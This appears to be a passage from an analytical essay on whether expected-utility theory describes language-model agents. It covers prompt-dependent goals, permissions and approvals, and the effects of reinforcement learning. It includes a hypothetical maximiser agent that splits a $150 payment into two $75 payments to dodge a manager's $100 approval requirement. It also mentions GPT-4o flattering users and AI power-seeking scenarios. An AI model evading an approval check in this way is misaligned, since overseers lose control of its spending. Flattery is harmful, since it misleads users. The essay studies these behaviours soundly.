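Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the limits of computation. He thinks they rule out the scenario in which AI systems with very different goals all seek power and resources. He argues that nobody can calculate a realistic utility function, because the things people value are too numerous and interact in too many ways. For example, choosing between consumer goods might involve 24 criteria, each of which needs a score and a weight, and any of the 276 pairs of criteria might interact.

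His argument works well against a complete formula for human values. But a goal like "the number of paperclips" is easy to write down, and the hard part is finding the best action. Limited computation makes exact maximisation impossible, but a program may still work out that resources such as money would help.

### Dependence on the prompt

Heylighen is more persuasive about where a language model's goals come from. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so evolution gave them goals of their own. A language model, in his view, gets its goals from the user's prompt. If one user asks it to negotiate a low rent and another a high one, no single utility function over rents predicts both conversations, but the assumption that the model does what the user asks predicts them fairly well.

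A single utility function would still describe the model if it could depend on every detail of the prompt, but such a function would fit any behaviour, as Shah's construction did for the twitching robot. In Zhou and Ackerman's results, changing "skilled" to "world-class" affected the quality of the writing more than changing whose lives were at stake did. A useful description would therefore have to separate the features of a prompt that change the model's aims from those that change only how well it writes.

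Heylighen goes too far in concluding that language models have no autonomous goals at all, since training can leave habits that nobody asked for, such as GPT-4o's flattery of its users. His paper is an argument from biology and philosophy and includes no experiments on models.

### Tools, permissions and approvals

A deployed language model is part of a larger system. Its tools determine what it can do, its permissions rule out some actions, its budget limits how long it can continue, and a person may have to approve important steps. An expected-utility model of the language model alone leaves out these factors, while one of the whole system doesn't separate their effects on behaviour from the language model's own.

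Suppose an office uses an agent to order supplies, and the manager rejects every order it places with one company. An observer who saw only the completed orders would fit a utility function that gave that company a low value. But the preference would be the manager's, and it would disappear from the records when she left. Similarly, an agent that always stops after 50 purchases may look as if it has a finite goal when it has only run out of money.

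Restrictions can also hide differences between agents. Suppose a part costs $150, the manager must approve any payment over $100, and she says yes 80% of the time. If getting the part is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, asking has an expected utility of 0.8. A maximiser that cared only about the part would ask, and so would an agent that had learned to respect the purpose of the limit. They behave identically until a supplier offers to split the bill into two payments of $75. The maximiser would then accept, because this raises its expected utility to 1, while the other agent would still ask the manager.

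*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the problem remains even if the observer knows the agent's utility function and the agent maximises it perfectly. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In the patients it learned from, treatment 1 succeeded 60% of the time and treatment 0 succeeded 40%. The AI then has to treat patients who are taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level.

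Two different causal models of the disease fit everything anyone has observed. Under one, treatment 1 will now succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 will succeed 40% of the time and treatment 0 80%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past decisions which model it has learned, and so which treatment it will choose.

Observed behaviour still provides some information about what an agent will do in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision there, and it is generally easier to satisfy when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. This favours testing an agent with the permissions it will have in use. Giving it a new tool or removing an approval step changes its environment, and a good record from before the change may not be enough to predict what it will do afterwards.

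### Longer tasks and more reinforcement learning

Expected utility may describe future language models better than current ones. Levine gives two reasons. Competition may favour agents that pursue an objective consistently, and reinforcement learning trains agents to increase an explicit score. The trained system need not adopt that score as its goal, but long training on difficult tasks could still penalise distraction, contradictory plans and wasted effort.

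Levine reports that in 2019 AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person seconds, and that by May 2026 they did so on tasks that would take about sixteen hours. Completing such a long task requires hundreds of decisions that serve the same end, and it would be strange to describe them without mentioning that end. This is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour within a task, but it doesn't show that the agent has the same goal in the next task, or any preferences about what happens after it finishes.

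Theory also supports the part of the model that deals with beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Anyone who knows such an agent's policy can estimate the probabilities that govern its environment, and the estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer sequences of goals. In this sense, a broadly capable agent must contain an accurate model of the world. But the theorem concerns agents that pursue whatever goal someone gives them, so it gives no reason to expect a fixed utility function.

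The finding that longer attempts are more erratic is compatible with this trend. Suppose an early agent's squared bias and variance on a task are both 0.20, and a later agent's are 0.02 and 0.08. The later agent has a quarter of the error, so it is much better described as maximising the intended goal. But variance makes up 80% of its error, compared with 50% for the early agent. Expected utility could therefore become a better description of what agents do when they succeed and still describe their failures poorly.

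The ladder experiment gives the clearest sign that training makes preferences more orderly. GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the comparisons when it had been trained only to predict text, and at least 70.7% after further training. Ajayi and colleagues measured the earlier version's choices differently, and the later training included more than reinforcement learning, so some of the increase may come from the change in measurement or from the other training. The increase is still large for a single family of models, and larger than any they found from increasing a model's size.

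The seven models that ignored the sponsor's promises already gave very orderly answers, so more orderly answers would not be enough to make a model a maximiser. A more informative experiment would repeat the writing competition with one model at several stages of reinforcement learning. If the model began to do better work when promised outcomes it ranked highly, without any appeal to try harder, its fitted utilities would be predicting its effort as well as its answers.
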